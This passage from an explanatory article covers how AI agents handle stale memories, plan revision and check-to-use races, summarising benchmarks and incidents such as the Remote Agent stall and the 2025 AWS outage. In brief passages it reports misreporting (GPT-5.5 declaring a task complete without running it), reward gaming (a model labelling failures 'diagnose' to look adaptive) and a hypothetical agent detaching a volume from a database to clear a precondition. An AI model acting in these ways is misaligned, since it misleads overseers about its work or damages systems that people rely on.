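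To find out why, the researchers varied four features of the note independently: its date, its label, its apparent source and its position in the prompt. Dating the old note later than the calendar entry made the 8-billion-parameter model follow it 56 percentage points more often, compared with 26 points for the smallest model. A one-day gap was enough to produce this effect, and longer gaps added little. Removing the label that identified the text as a note made models follow it 23 to 39 points more often, while making its source look official added only 11 to 14 points.

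The larger models could read the dates correctly, so their mistake was to trust a misleading date. An agent could create such a date itself. Suppose the cloud provider reports at 10:40 that a server is now using the volume. At 10:50, the agent saves a note saying "volume unused", based on its 10:00 listing. The note is newer than the provider's message, but the observation behind it is 40 minutes older. To avoid this, the agent should store the time of the observation as well as the time it wrote the note.

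When Hu and Ramachandran gave the source and date of both the old and the new fact, accuracy rose from 41% to 95% for the largest model and from 49% to 79% for the smallest. Removing the old fact raised accuracy to at least 95% at every size. An instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made models follow the old note more often. Tests with three Llama models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest followed stale memories less often. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so a misleading date might affect larger ones less.

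A memory search can also make the choice harder by returning outdated facts. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. A search that ranked statements by their similarity to the question put an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions. Putting the newer of the top two results first reduced this to 5%, but the old statements still appeared further down.

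Those extra statements can make models much less accurate. Murshed compared a memory that replaced old versions of a fact with one that kept everything. Both returned the same top result for every question. But when the statements had no dates, the two models reading the full results were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points less accurate with the memory that kept everything.

The memory system LightMem had a similar problem in *STALE*. For questions with a false assumption, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the answers, still got 99% of those questions wrong.

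### Revising memory when evidence arrives

These results suggest settling conflicts before the model has to answer or act. *STALE* presents a memory system called CUPMem that does this whenever it stores a new conversation. It extracts anything that may have changed, such as the user's physical condition. It then searches for older entries in the same category and in others that the change might affect, such as the user's daily routine. A language model classifies each old entry as valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. When a question arrives later, CUPMem treats only the valid entries as current and blocks assumptions that rely on the others.

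CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%. With CUPMem, the model correctly answered 90% of direct questions and 77% of questions with false assumptions, but only 38% of ordinary requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63% on ordinary requests without CUPMem. The grading may explain part of CUPMem's low score on these requests, because it counts vague advice as a failure. A model could also recognize that the bike commute is out of date without working out that it should suggest a taxi.

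CUPMem works only with categories its designers defined in advance, so it could miss changes that don't fit them. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. An agent that receives many updates but rarely uses its memory would pay for a lot of revisions that never affect what it does.

Revising memory can also destroy correct information. *DyadMem* (2026) evaluated 20 language models on several memory-management tasks. When given the right memories, the models answered 79% to 96% of questions correctly. But when they had to update a set of correct memories, 84% of the deletions proposed by open-weight models and 78% of those proposed by proprietary models were mistakes. Larger models were not consistently better. Marking an entry as outdated is therefore safer than deleting it.

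A system also has to recognise when two statements are about the same fact. Murshed tested a method that matched people and organisations by their full names. The method's top result was current for 97% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A method with a list of short forms reached 78%. This should be less of a problem for an agent that manages cloud storage, because each volume has a unique identifier. But the agent's notes need to include the identifier, since "the old test disk" could later refer to several volumes.

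Finding the outdated entry may not be enough, because the agent may have drawn other conclusions from it. From "volume has no users", it might have concluded that the volume was safe to delete and then planned to delete it at 11:00. PACMI stores links that show which memories support others. When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI follows the links and changes the status of everything that depends on it. If a server started using the volume, "volume has no users" would become outdated, "safe to delete" would need checking, and the planned deletion would remain only as a record of an earlier decision.

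In the late 1970s, truth maintenance systems already recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held. The causal links in a classical plan contain similar information.

Wang and colleagues compared PACMI with several other memory systems on 300 questions, using DeepSeek-V4-pro to write the answers. PACMI got 3 wrong, while the next best system got 29 wrong. The entire difference came from questions that assumed an old fact was still true. Most of the improvement came from a separate step in which a model checks each question for outdated assumptions and points them out before the main model answers. Without that step, PACMI got 50 of the 100 such questions wrong, even though the new evidence was nearly always in the model's context.

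Following the links mattered less. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model could see up to five items when it answered, so it could usually work out the consequences itself. The links might be more useful in a large memory, where the new evidence and its distant consequences are less likely to appear together.

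People had also supplied the correct links in advance. A real agent would have to record them as it formed each belief, and any link it missed would leave a false conclusion in place. The check for outdated assumptions also adds a model call to almost every question. Over the whole test, PACMI made 400 extra calls, compared with 100 for the other systems that updated their memories.

The comparison also supports keeping old entries. One of the other systems had a language model rewrite memories when new evidence arrived. It answered every question about the current situation correctly, but only 42% of questions about the past, mostly because it had overwritten the earlier facts.

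Memories can also keep links to the evidence behind them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* with WikiTrace, a system that stores short lessons from an agent's earlier tasks. Each lesson links to a summary and a full record of the task it came from. The agent starts with the lessons and can open a record when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed task.

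On eight sets of tasks, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-flash averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their links. Of the tasks it could usually solve without memory, the agent failed 9.7% when run again without memory, 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links as well. The lessons alone therefore did not increase failures overall. Running the agent with the links cost only 17% more than running it with the lessons alone. With GLM-5.3-flash, the links added 1.8 points on three sets of tasks.

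WikiTrace mainly catches lessons that were wrong from the start or don't apply to the current task. An old record can't show what has changed since. If the agent followed a link from "volume unused" to its source, it would find the 10:00 listing, which shows no users. But it would also see that the note comes from a single observation made an hour earlier, so it would know to request a new listing before deleting anything.

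## Whether to continue, repair or replan after a change

Suppose the agent rechecks the volume and the archive at 10:40 and finds that something has changed since 10:00. It can continue with its plan, repair it by altering only the steps the change affects, or replan by dropping the remaining steps and computing a new plan from the current state.

Replanning after every change often wastes time. If a colleague changes the volume's billing label, the plan still works because no remaining step depends on the label. If the archive is full at 10:40 but a cleanup job will make room by 10:45, the problem will be gone before the copy starts. And if a faster archive would save one minute but the agent needs three minutes to work out a new plan, replanning loses two minutes.

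### Why agents shouldn't keep reopening decisions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are useful because people don't constantly reconsider them. Someone who has decided to take the 9:00 train can work out when to leave home and whom to meet without comparing trains again each time. This saves people's limited capacity for reasoning and lets others rely on the traveller's plans. Intentions aren't final, though, and the traveller should think again if the train company cancels the 9:00.

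Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). The agent's existing plans filter new options. It considers an option in detail if the option fits those plans, and normally discards it otherwise. An override can let an incompatible option through if it seems important enough to reopen the plan. For example, a suggestion to compress the volume conflicts with the plan to delete it, so the agent would discard the suggestion. A message that the legal department needs the disk as evidence also conflicts with the plan, but it should trigger the override.

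The override saves effort only if it takes much less computation than full deliberation, so it will sometimes be wrong. The agent will discard some options that it would have adopted if it had deliberated fully, and reopen some plans only to confirm them. Missing a better option isn't always a flaw in the design, because finding it might have taken more effort than it was worth.

### Bold and cautious agents

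How readily an agent should reconsider its plan depends on its environment. To study this, Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated robot in an unpredictable, changing world and made both adjustable (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version in which an agent moves around a grid and scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step.

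Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that interrupted a plan only after certain events, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than those that never reconsidered a plan partway through.

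A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent moves one square a second, its next hole is always ten squares away, and holes disappear at random. The bold agent plans once per hole and discovers only on arrival that a hole has gone. The cautious agent plans before every step, so it finds out at the next step. A third agent plans once per hole but is notified immediately if the hole disappears, without spending time checking. The last three columns give the average number of holes each agent reaches in 1,000 seconds.

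| Time to make a plan | Average life of a hole | Bold | Cautious | Replans when notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 89 | 86 | 94 |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 36 | 47 | 57 |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 81 | 45 | 86 |
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 30 | 14 | 50 |

The cautious agent beats the bold one only in the second row. When planning takes a full second, the cautious agent spends half its time planning, and in the fast-changing world most holes disappear before it reaches them. The third agent does best throughout, but only because something else monitors the hole for it. The calculation also leaves out nearer holes that appear on the way, which would give the cautious agent another reason to reconsider.

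A designer who chooses a bold or cautious policy in advance has to know what the environment will be like. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, instead let the agent decide as it goes. Its default is to carry out the next step of its plan. Before each step, it estimates:

value of deliberating = expected gain from a better action − cost of the time spent deliberating

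Like a check, deliberation is useful only if it might change what the agent does. The agent deliberates only if it expects to save more time than the deliberation takes. Suppose it needs three minutes to think through a new plan, and there is a 20% chance that this would save it ten minutes. The expected saving is two minutes, less than the three spent thinking, so the agent should carry on. If the chance were 40%, the expected saving would be four minutes, and it should stop and think.

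In Tileworld, agents that used this method outperformed agents with fixed policies. The method relies on shortcuts, because working out the exact value of deliberating could take longer than the deliberation itself. The agent considers only one round of deliberation and assumes this will settle its next action. It also needs to know in advance how its environment tends to change. Schut and Wooldridge assume this pattern stays the same throughout, which wouldn't be true of cloud storage with maintenance windows.

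### Remembering why a plan was best

An agent can avoid much of this estimation if it remembers why it chose its plan. Christian Fritz and Sheila McIlraith developed this approach in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007). It extends the idea of watching the reasons for a plan as well as its preconditions, and works roughly as follows:

1. While planning, the agent keeps the rival plans it considered. For each one, it stores what would make the plan possible and a formula for its cost, so that it can recalculate the cost later.
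2. For each step of the chosen plan, it works out which facts must hold just before that step for the rest of the plan to work and still be the best option.
3. When the world differs from what it expected, it looks for stored conditions that mention the changed facts. If there are none, it continues.
4. Otherwise, it re-evaluates only those conditions. It replans if the chosen plan no longer works or a rival may now be better.

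Suppose the agent has to copy its snapshot to an archive in another region, through either a northern or a southern relay. The northern route takes 20 minutes to the relay and 15 from there to the archive, or 35 in total. The southern route takes 25 and 20 minutes, or 45 in total. The agent chooses the northern route and stores two conditions for keeping it:

- Before the copy starts, both northern links must work, and the whole northern route must take no longer than the southern one.
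- Once the data is at the northern relay, the second northern link must work, and it must take no longer than starting again on the southern route.

| Change | Before the copy starts | With the data at the northern relay |
|---|---|---|
| The archive gets a new billing label | Continue, since no condition mentions the label | Continue, since no condition mentions the label |
| The second northern link slows from 15 to 22 minutes | Continue: 42 minutes against 45 | Continue: 22 minutes against 45 |
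| The second southern link speeds up from 20 to 8 minutes | Replan: 35 minutes against 33 | Continue: 15 minutes against 33 |
| The second northern link fails | Replan | Replan |

The right response to the faster southern link depends on when the change happens, because by the second stage the agent has already travelled the first 20 minutes of the northern route.

The comparison doesn't include the time it takes to replan. If the agent needed three minutes to find the southern route again, it would lose a minute by switching. Here it has already stored that route, so switching adds almost no planning time.

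The decision is harder for real planners because they leave most rival plans unfinished and often have only an optimistic estimate of each one's cost. If a change lowers one of these estimates below the cost of the current plan, the current plan may still be the best, but the agent has to search further to find out.

A language-model agent that writes only a list of steps could get some of the benefit by adding a note such as "northern route, because it takes 35 minutes and the southern takes 45". After a change, the agent would know which two travel times to compare, but it would still miss any route it had never considered.

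### Repairing a plan that others rely on

If the current plan no longer works, the agent may not need to replace all of it. For example, if someone removes the snapshot before the agent copies it, the agent can add one step to take another snapshot and keep the rest of the plan. Planning from scratch might produce a shorter plan, such as copying the volume straight to a different archive, but the agent would have to consider many more possibilities.

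A new plan can also disrupt other people's arrangements. Suppose the owner has approved the deletion provided a copy is in a particular archive, and another team has booked time at 10:55 to test that copy. The repaired plan keeps both arrangements if the new snapshot is ready in time. If the agent switches to a different archive to save two minutes, it needs a new approval and the other team has to change its test. The agent should consider this disruption, as well as the time it spends planning, when it compares plans.

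Repair can go badly wrong if the agent treats every false precondition as an obstacle to remove. If a colleague has attached the volume to a database server, the agent could make "volume has no users" true again by detaching it. The remaining steps would then work, but the database would lose access to the volume. The precondition was there because the company wanted to delete only volumes that nobody needed, and someone now needs this one. Before repairing a plan, the agent must check whether its goal still makes sense. Here it doesn't, so the agent should abstain from deleting the volume.

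If the agent drops a plan, others may need to know. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) considers trucks and planes that deliver items together. If a truck starts driving away from its destination, detecting this before the delivery is late lets its partners warn it or make other plans. The method estimates whether each action brings the truck closer to the goal, and classifies the commitment as abandoned if too many actions don't. The threshold allows for some detours, since the truck may have other goals.

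This method detected abandoned commitments in nearly all of the tests, but it assumes that the observer knows the goal and can see every action. People who work with a language-model agent may see only its final result. The agent can tell them when it changes its plan so that they don't have to guess.

Each time an agent replans, it may also forget what it has learned. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task had hidden constraints. For example, the house might have no iron, or the user might worry about tools that get very hot. The model learned of a constraint only when it proposed a plan that violated it, and then had to propose another.

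GPT-5 did best, solving 68% of the tasks. On average, the models broke constraints they had already discovered about 0.8 times per task. About 18% of attempts ended early because the model neither found a valid plan nor ran into a new constraint for two turns in a row. The constraints were there from the start, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle outside changes, and it doesn't compare new plans with repairs. But it shows that a model can bring back an earlier problem while fixing the latest one, so the agent should check any new plan against everything it has learned so far.

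### How language models handle a change partway through

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the world changes while the agent is working. In one, the agent has to send insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle has left, an emergency shortens the clinic's opening hours and moves the delivery deadline from 17:00 to 10:00. The agent has to stop the first delivery and send a faster vehicle by a direct route. Other tasks involve expired bookings, blocked roads and failures that spread from one warehouse to others. In 30 tasks, the change makes success impossible, and the agent should recognise this and tell the user.

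Each model attempted the tasks three times and could ask a simulated user for information. The table gives average success rates for some of them.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 31% | 24% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 30% | 24% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 28% | 16% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 13% |
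| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 9% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on similar tasks | 29% | 20% | 14% | 64% | 27% |

The tasks would be hard for some models even if nothing changed, so Hui and colleagues retested four models with the changes removed. All four did better, but they ranked in a different order. A model's score in a static world therefore poorly predicts how well it copes with change.

They describe three common types of failure. Some agents kept acting on the old state, for instance by retrying a route that was now blocked. Others noticed a problem but misunderstood it, for instance by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. A third group adapted but didn't check the result. One agent moved supplies to where they were needed and then stopped, although there still weren't enough.

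Hui and colleagues don't count how often each type occurred, so we can't tell from their results whether agents more often miss changes or mishandle them. The first type can occur even when an agent receives new information. The agent that retried the blocked route was getting new results from its tools but made little use of them.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on successful examples that a language model had edited so that the agent diagnosed the change, looked at the world again, and checked the final result. The trained model solved 25% of the tasks with fewer than half as many tool calls as a version trained on unedited examples, which solved 23%. Further training by trial and error raised its success rate to 27%. Most of the improvement in success rate therefore came from practice on tasks of this kind, while the editing mainly made the agent more efficient.

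### Missing the problem or mishandling it

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages of recovery. Its system, AGNI, starts with a command-line task that GPT-5.5 can solve. GPT-5.5 lists the assumptions behind the successful attempts, such as write access to a certain folder, and then alters the environment to make one of them false. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. The instructions stay the same, so the agent has to discover the change for itself.

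AGNI makes the change before the agent starts, so the agent is working from an unchecked assumption rather than an outdated observation. The test measures how an agent recovers when an assumption fails, but not whether it would recheck something it had observed earlier.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, with five attempts at each. The average success rate was lower on the altered tasks in all three sets, falling from 84% to 53%, from 64% to 38%, and from 56% to 40%. The next table covers five of the models on the largest set, which has 140 pairs. The last column gives the share of attempts at altered tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach without fixing it.

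| Model | Success, original | Success, altered | Repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% | 10% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 93% | 75% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 62% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 29% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 72% | 36% | 41% |

GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi 2.6 on the original tasks but much worse on the altered ones. GPT-5.5 may have an advantage here, since AGNI discards altered tasks that GPT-5.5 can't solve.

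To find out where recovery broke down, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts on this set:

| Stage the agent reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Identified the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Found a method that got past the problem | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised problems equally often, so the difference between them came from what they did next. Grok 4.20 often detected a problem but didn't identify its cause or find a way around it. Singh and colleagues emphasise this kind of failure.

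The same figures suggest a different weakness in GPT-5.5. It usually recovered once it detected a problem, but in about 19% of attempts it never detected one. In one task, it had to build a login service, and AGNI had added a setting that stopped the service from starting. In one failed attempt, GPT-5.5 built the program, confirmed that the file existed and declared the task complete without starting the program, so it never saw the error. In a successful attempt, it started the program, read the error and fixed the configuration. For a model this capable, an extra check of the result may therefore help more than better replanning.

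Singh and colleagues also described the change to the agent in its instructions. This recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance (59% to 82% across models). The description told the agent both that something had changed and what the cause was, so the result doesn't show which of the two it had been missing. The other 28% of the loss remained, so agents sometimes fail even when told exactly what has changed.

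Training on altered tasks helped the small model Qwen3-8B. After ordinary training, it solved 57% of original tasks and 11% of altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, it solved 60% of original tasks and 29% of altered ones. Training it to label each command with a purpose, such as "diagnose" or "revise", raised the share of altered tasks it solved to 38%.

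Rewarding the labels was less successful. One version of the training gave the model extra reward for trying new fixes after it had labelled a command "diagnose" or "revise". The model learned to look as though it was adapting, using those labels after 88% of failures instead of 32%, but it solved only 25% of the altered tasks.

STT-Arena and AGNI include only changes that break the original plan. An agent that replanned after every change would lose only time in these tests, so they can't measure whether models keep a plan when it still works.

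### Looking early, and thinking for too long

Agents may also miss changes because they stop looking. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game where the agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, seeing only the squares around it. Conditions shift every 25 steps, and hazards can spread at any time. The agent can use energy to see further or to reveal unknown squares.

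The stronger models made most of their checks in the first few steps and then almost stopped checking, although the world kept changing. Their success rates ranged from 22% to 50%, depending on the model and the size of the grid. We can't tell how much the lack of later checks contributed to their failures. Checks used energy, the agent always saw its immediate surroundings, and a log reported some of the changes.

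*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The agent doesn't have to look for changes, because the surrounding program adds notifications of important events to the prompt before each call to the model. In the tests of adaptability, the user might ask the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend, and to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking did best, at 42%, followed by GPT-5 at 40%. Froger and colleagues don't report how many failures came from ignoring a notification and how many from responding badly. Since the user often says in advance what to do if something changes, these tasks require less independent replanning than those in *STT-Arena*.

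One group of scenarios adds irrelevant events, such as spam emails, which a good agent should ignore. It also adds random tool failures, so the scores don't separately measure how well models ignore irrelevant events.

The clock keeps running while the model thinks, as it did for the agents in Tileworld. Some scenarios have deadlines. For example, the agent might have to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 became better at adapting when it reasoned for longer, but worse at meeting deadlines:

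| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Adaptability | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 19% | 5% |
| Low | 30% | 2% |
| High | 40% | 0% |

GPT-5 at high effort scored 0% on Froger and colleagues' tasks with deadlines, but 34% when they stopped counting the time it spent generating its answers. In about a third of those tasks, it could work out what to do, but not in time. Froger and colleagues suggest using quick, shallow reasoning for routine steps and saving longer deliberation for the steps that need it.

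## Changes between the last check and the action

Suppose the agent has decided to go ahead with the deletion. At 11:00:00 it asks the cloud provider who is using the volume, and the provider reports no users. At 11:00:04 a colleague attaches the volume to a database server. At 11:00:10 the agent sends the delete command and deletes a disk that is in use, even though it checked the right fact ten seconds earlier.

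This is a check-to-use race, a failure in which the world changes after a check but before the action that relies on it. Programmers call it TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". It is a race because the outcome depends on who acts first. If the colleague had tried to attach the volume at 11:00:12, the attempt would have failed and the database would have lost nothing.

### Testing a file and then opening it by name

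The standard example comes from the Unix operating system. Some Unix programs run with administrator rights even when an ordinary user starts them. If such a program saves data to a file that the user names, it must not write to files that the user has no right to change. It therefore makes two calls to the system. The first asks whether the user may write to the file, and the second opens it. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe how a user can exploit the time between them:

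| Order | The program | The user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether the user may write to "X". The answer is yes, because "X" is the user's own file. | |
| 2 | | Makes the name "X" refer to the system's password file. |
| 3 | Opens "X". This succeeds because the program has administrator rights. | |
| 4 | Writes the user's data into the password file. | |

Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

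The swap works because Unix looks up a file's name each time a program uses it. Once a program has opened a file, it can instead use a file descriptor, which keeps referring to that file whatever happens to the name. If the check and the action both use the descriptor, nobody can substitute another file between them.

Like a descriptor, the volume's unique identifier can't be made to refer to a different disk. But it doesn't prevent the race at 11:00, because the same disk can gain a user after the check. Bishop and Dilger likewise distinguish a change in what a name refers to from a change in the object itself.

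They also give two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The program must leave a gap between one step and a later step that relies on it, and someone untrusted must be able to change the relevant fact during that gap. For accidental changes, the second condition is met if anyone else, trusted or not, can change the fact. If only the agent's own account could attach volumes, the ten-second gap would be harmless.

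### Why another check doesn't close the gap

A second check at 11:00:09 would catch the colleague's change at 11:00:04, but it would miss a change at 11:00:09.5. Some time passes between the last check and the action, however many checks the agent makes.

If changes are accidental and happen at random, shortening the time between the check and the action reduces the risk roughly in proportion. A volume that comes into use once every ten hours on average has a 9.5% chance of doing so within an hour, but only a 0.028% chance within ten seconds. For a single deletion, that may be low enough to ignore. A company whose agents delete 1,000 such volumes a day would still delete one in use about twice a week.

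*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) proves that in the Unix case no number of extra checks is enough if the attacker can always act in time and no single call both checks the user's permission and gives the program a fixed reference to the file. The attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each check and the forbidden one back just after it. Every check is then made on the permitted file and every other call on the forbidden one, so the program never detects an inconsistency. The same argument applies wherever a program can't check something and acquire it in one indivisible step.

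Dean and Hu then dropped the second assumption. They proposed that the program check and open the file several times and confirm it gets the same file each time. With *k* extra rounds, an attacker has to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the attacker wins each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability about *p*²ᵏ⁺¹. Even a single race seemed hard to win, since in their tests an attack on the ordinary two-call program succeeded 14 times in a million on one 500 MHz computer.

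A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, defeated this defence in more than 90% of trials on each of three operating systems. The defence used the recommended seven extra rounds, and Dean and Hu had estimated that an attack would then succeed less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Their estimate was far too low because the attacker could influence the program's timing, so the races were not hard to win, and they were not independent.

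Accidental changes can also be more likely at the moment of an action than their average rate suggests. If one scheduled job deletes unused volumes at 11:00 and another assigns volumes to new servers at the same time, they will collide far more often than if they ran at random times.

### The Remote Agent stall

On 17 May 1999, at 11:04 a.m. California time, an AI system called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults. At about 7 a.m. the next day, the ground team noticed that it hadn't shut off the ion engine as planned. The planner was working normally, but the executive had stalled.

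Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, trace the stall to two tasks that ran side by side and woke each other with signals. The first task slept until the second signalled an event. A signal might also arrive while the first task was busy, so the system counted the signals. Before going to sleep, the first task compared the current count with the last one it had recorded. If the count had changed, it skipped the sleep and dealt with the new event. This normally worked, but not if the signal came just after the comparison:

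| Order | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counts, finds no new event and decides to wait. | |
| 2 | | Signals an event. The count goes up, but no task is waiting for the signal yet. |
| 3 | Goes to sleep until the next event. | |
| 4 | | Waits for a signal that only the first task can send. |

Each task was now waiting for the other, so neither could continue. The comparison was already a last-moment check, and the gap between it and the start of the wait was tiny. Both steps should have been inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt. The signal would then have come either before both steps or after both, and the first task would have responded to it either way.

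The stall didn't endanger the spacecraft, but the team stopped the experiment after it had met about 70% of its objectives. They found the cause that afternoon and wrote a fix. The mission's managers chose not to install it because it had received little testing and the stall was unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the flaw still in place and met the remaining objectives.

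*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes a different problem in that run. Supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, so the Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft no longer matched the spacecraft itself. The mismatch did no harm. The timing of a check made no difference here, because the system relied on a notification that never came.

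Ordinary testing is poor at finding races. The stall had never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground. But in 1997 Havelund and colleagues had found the same pattern of error in another part of the executive by using a model checker, a program that goes through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. They recommended a critical section. After that analysis ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody checked it with a model checker.

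### The AWS outage of October 2025

In the Remote Agent, the gap between the check and the action was too short for another check to help. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, a program relied on a check it had made much earlier. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the failure began in the system that tells other programs where to find DynamoDB, a database service that many AWS services use.

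Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has several such names, called endpoints. A component called the Planner regularly produces a plan that lists the addresses for every endpoint. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, apply these plans to one endpoint after another. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. The Enactor normally finishes so quickly that one check is enough.

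| Order | First Enactor | Second Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It is. | |
| 2 | Runs into unusual delays and keeps retrying several endpoints. | Picks up a much newer plan and quickly applies it to every endpoint. |
| 3 | | Starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. |
| 4 | Reaches DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaces the newer plan with its old one. | |
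| 5 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now in use. The endpoint loses all its addresses. |

The old plan still contained addresses when the first Enactor applied it, so DynamoDB became unreachable only when the clean-up deleted that plan. The first Enactor relied on its plan being the newest, which had been true when its run started. The clean-up chose which plans to delete by age, which is safe only if no endpoint is using an old one.

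Each Enactor changed an endpoint in a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, so two Enactors couldn't leave an endpoint with a mixture of two plans. But each Enactor tested its plan's age only once, at the start, outside these transactions. Testing it again before updating each endpoint would probably have prevented this outage, because the first Enactor was so far behind, but it would still have left a short gap between each test and the update.

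New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Deleting the active plan also left the Enactors unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

The consequences lasted much longer. AWS's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, holds a lease on each physical server and has to check the server's state every few minutes to maintain it. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage, and EC2 couldn't start new virtual servers on machines without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed replacing that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. The backlog resembled the one of confirmation requests from Waymo's cars, except that here the repeated attempts kept it going. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted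 some of the machines that managed the leases, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. Other effects continued until 2:20 p.m., and a few database clusters remained unavailable until the next day.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add safeguards against incorrect plans. It describes the original interaction between the two Enactors as unlikely, but an unlikely sequence has many chances to occur in a system that updates hundreds of thousands of DNS records.

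### How language-model agents widen the gap

An ordinary program can check a volume and delete it within a fraction of a second. An agent that does this with two tool calls takes longer, because the model has to read the result of the check and reason about it before writing the delete command. The volume can change during that time. Checking again doesn't help much, because the model needs another step to respond to the new result.

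Other pauses can be much longer. The table uses the volume that comes into use once every ten hours on average, and a loss of 20 if the agent wrongly deletes it:

| Between the check and the deletion | Length of the gap | Chance that the volume comes into use | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One script runs both commands | 0.1 seconds | 0.0003% | 0.00006 |
| The model reads the result and writes the command | 10 seconds | 0.03% | 0.006 |
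| A person approves the deletion | 30 minutes | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| The session stops in the evening and resumes in the morning | 15 hours | 78% | 15.5 |

If each check carries a penalty of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, rechecking is clearly worthwhile after an approval or an overnight break, but not after a ten-second gap.

Approval can make an agent less safe if the agent treats it as the final check. The person approves what the agent showed them, which in this case is the deletion of a volume that had no users at 11:00. If they approve it at 11:30, the agent's information is half an hour old, so it should check again before deleting the volume. If a server is now using the volume, the approval no longer covers the deletion.

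A resumed session has a similar problem. The check may be the last entry in the transcript, with nothing to show that a night has passed. If the agent had already written the delete command when the session stopped, the surrounding program might run it on resuming without calling the model. The program should therefore treat any check from before the break as out of date.

### Races between tool calls

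In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for these gaps in ordinary office tasks. They started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and workplace environments. They removed tasks that test whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and tasks that need only one tool call. The remaining 66 form the benchmark TOCTOU-Bench.

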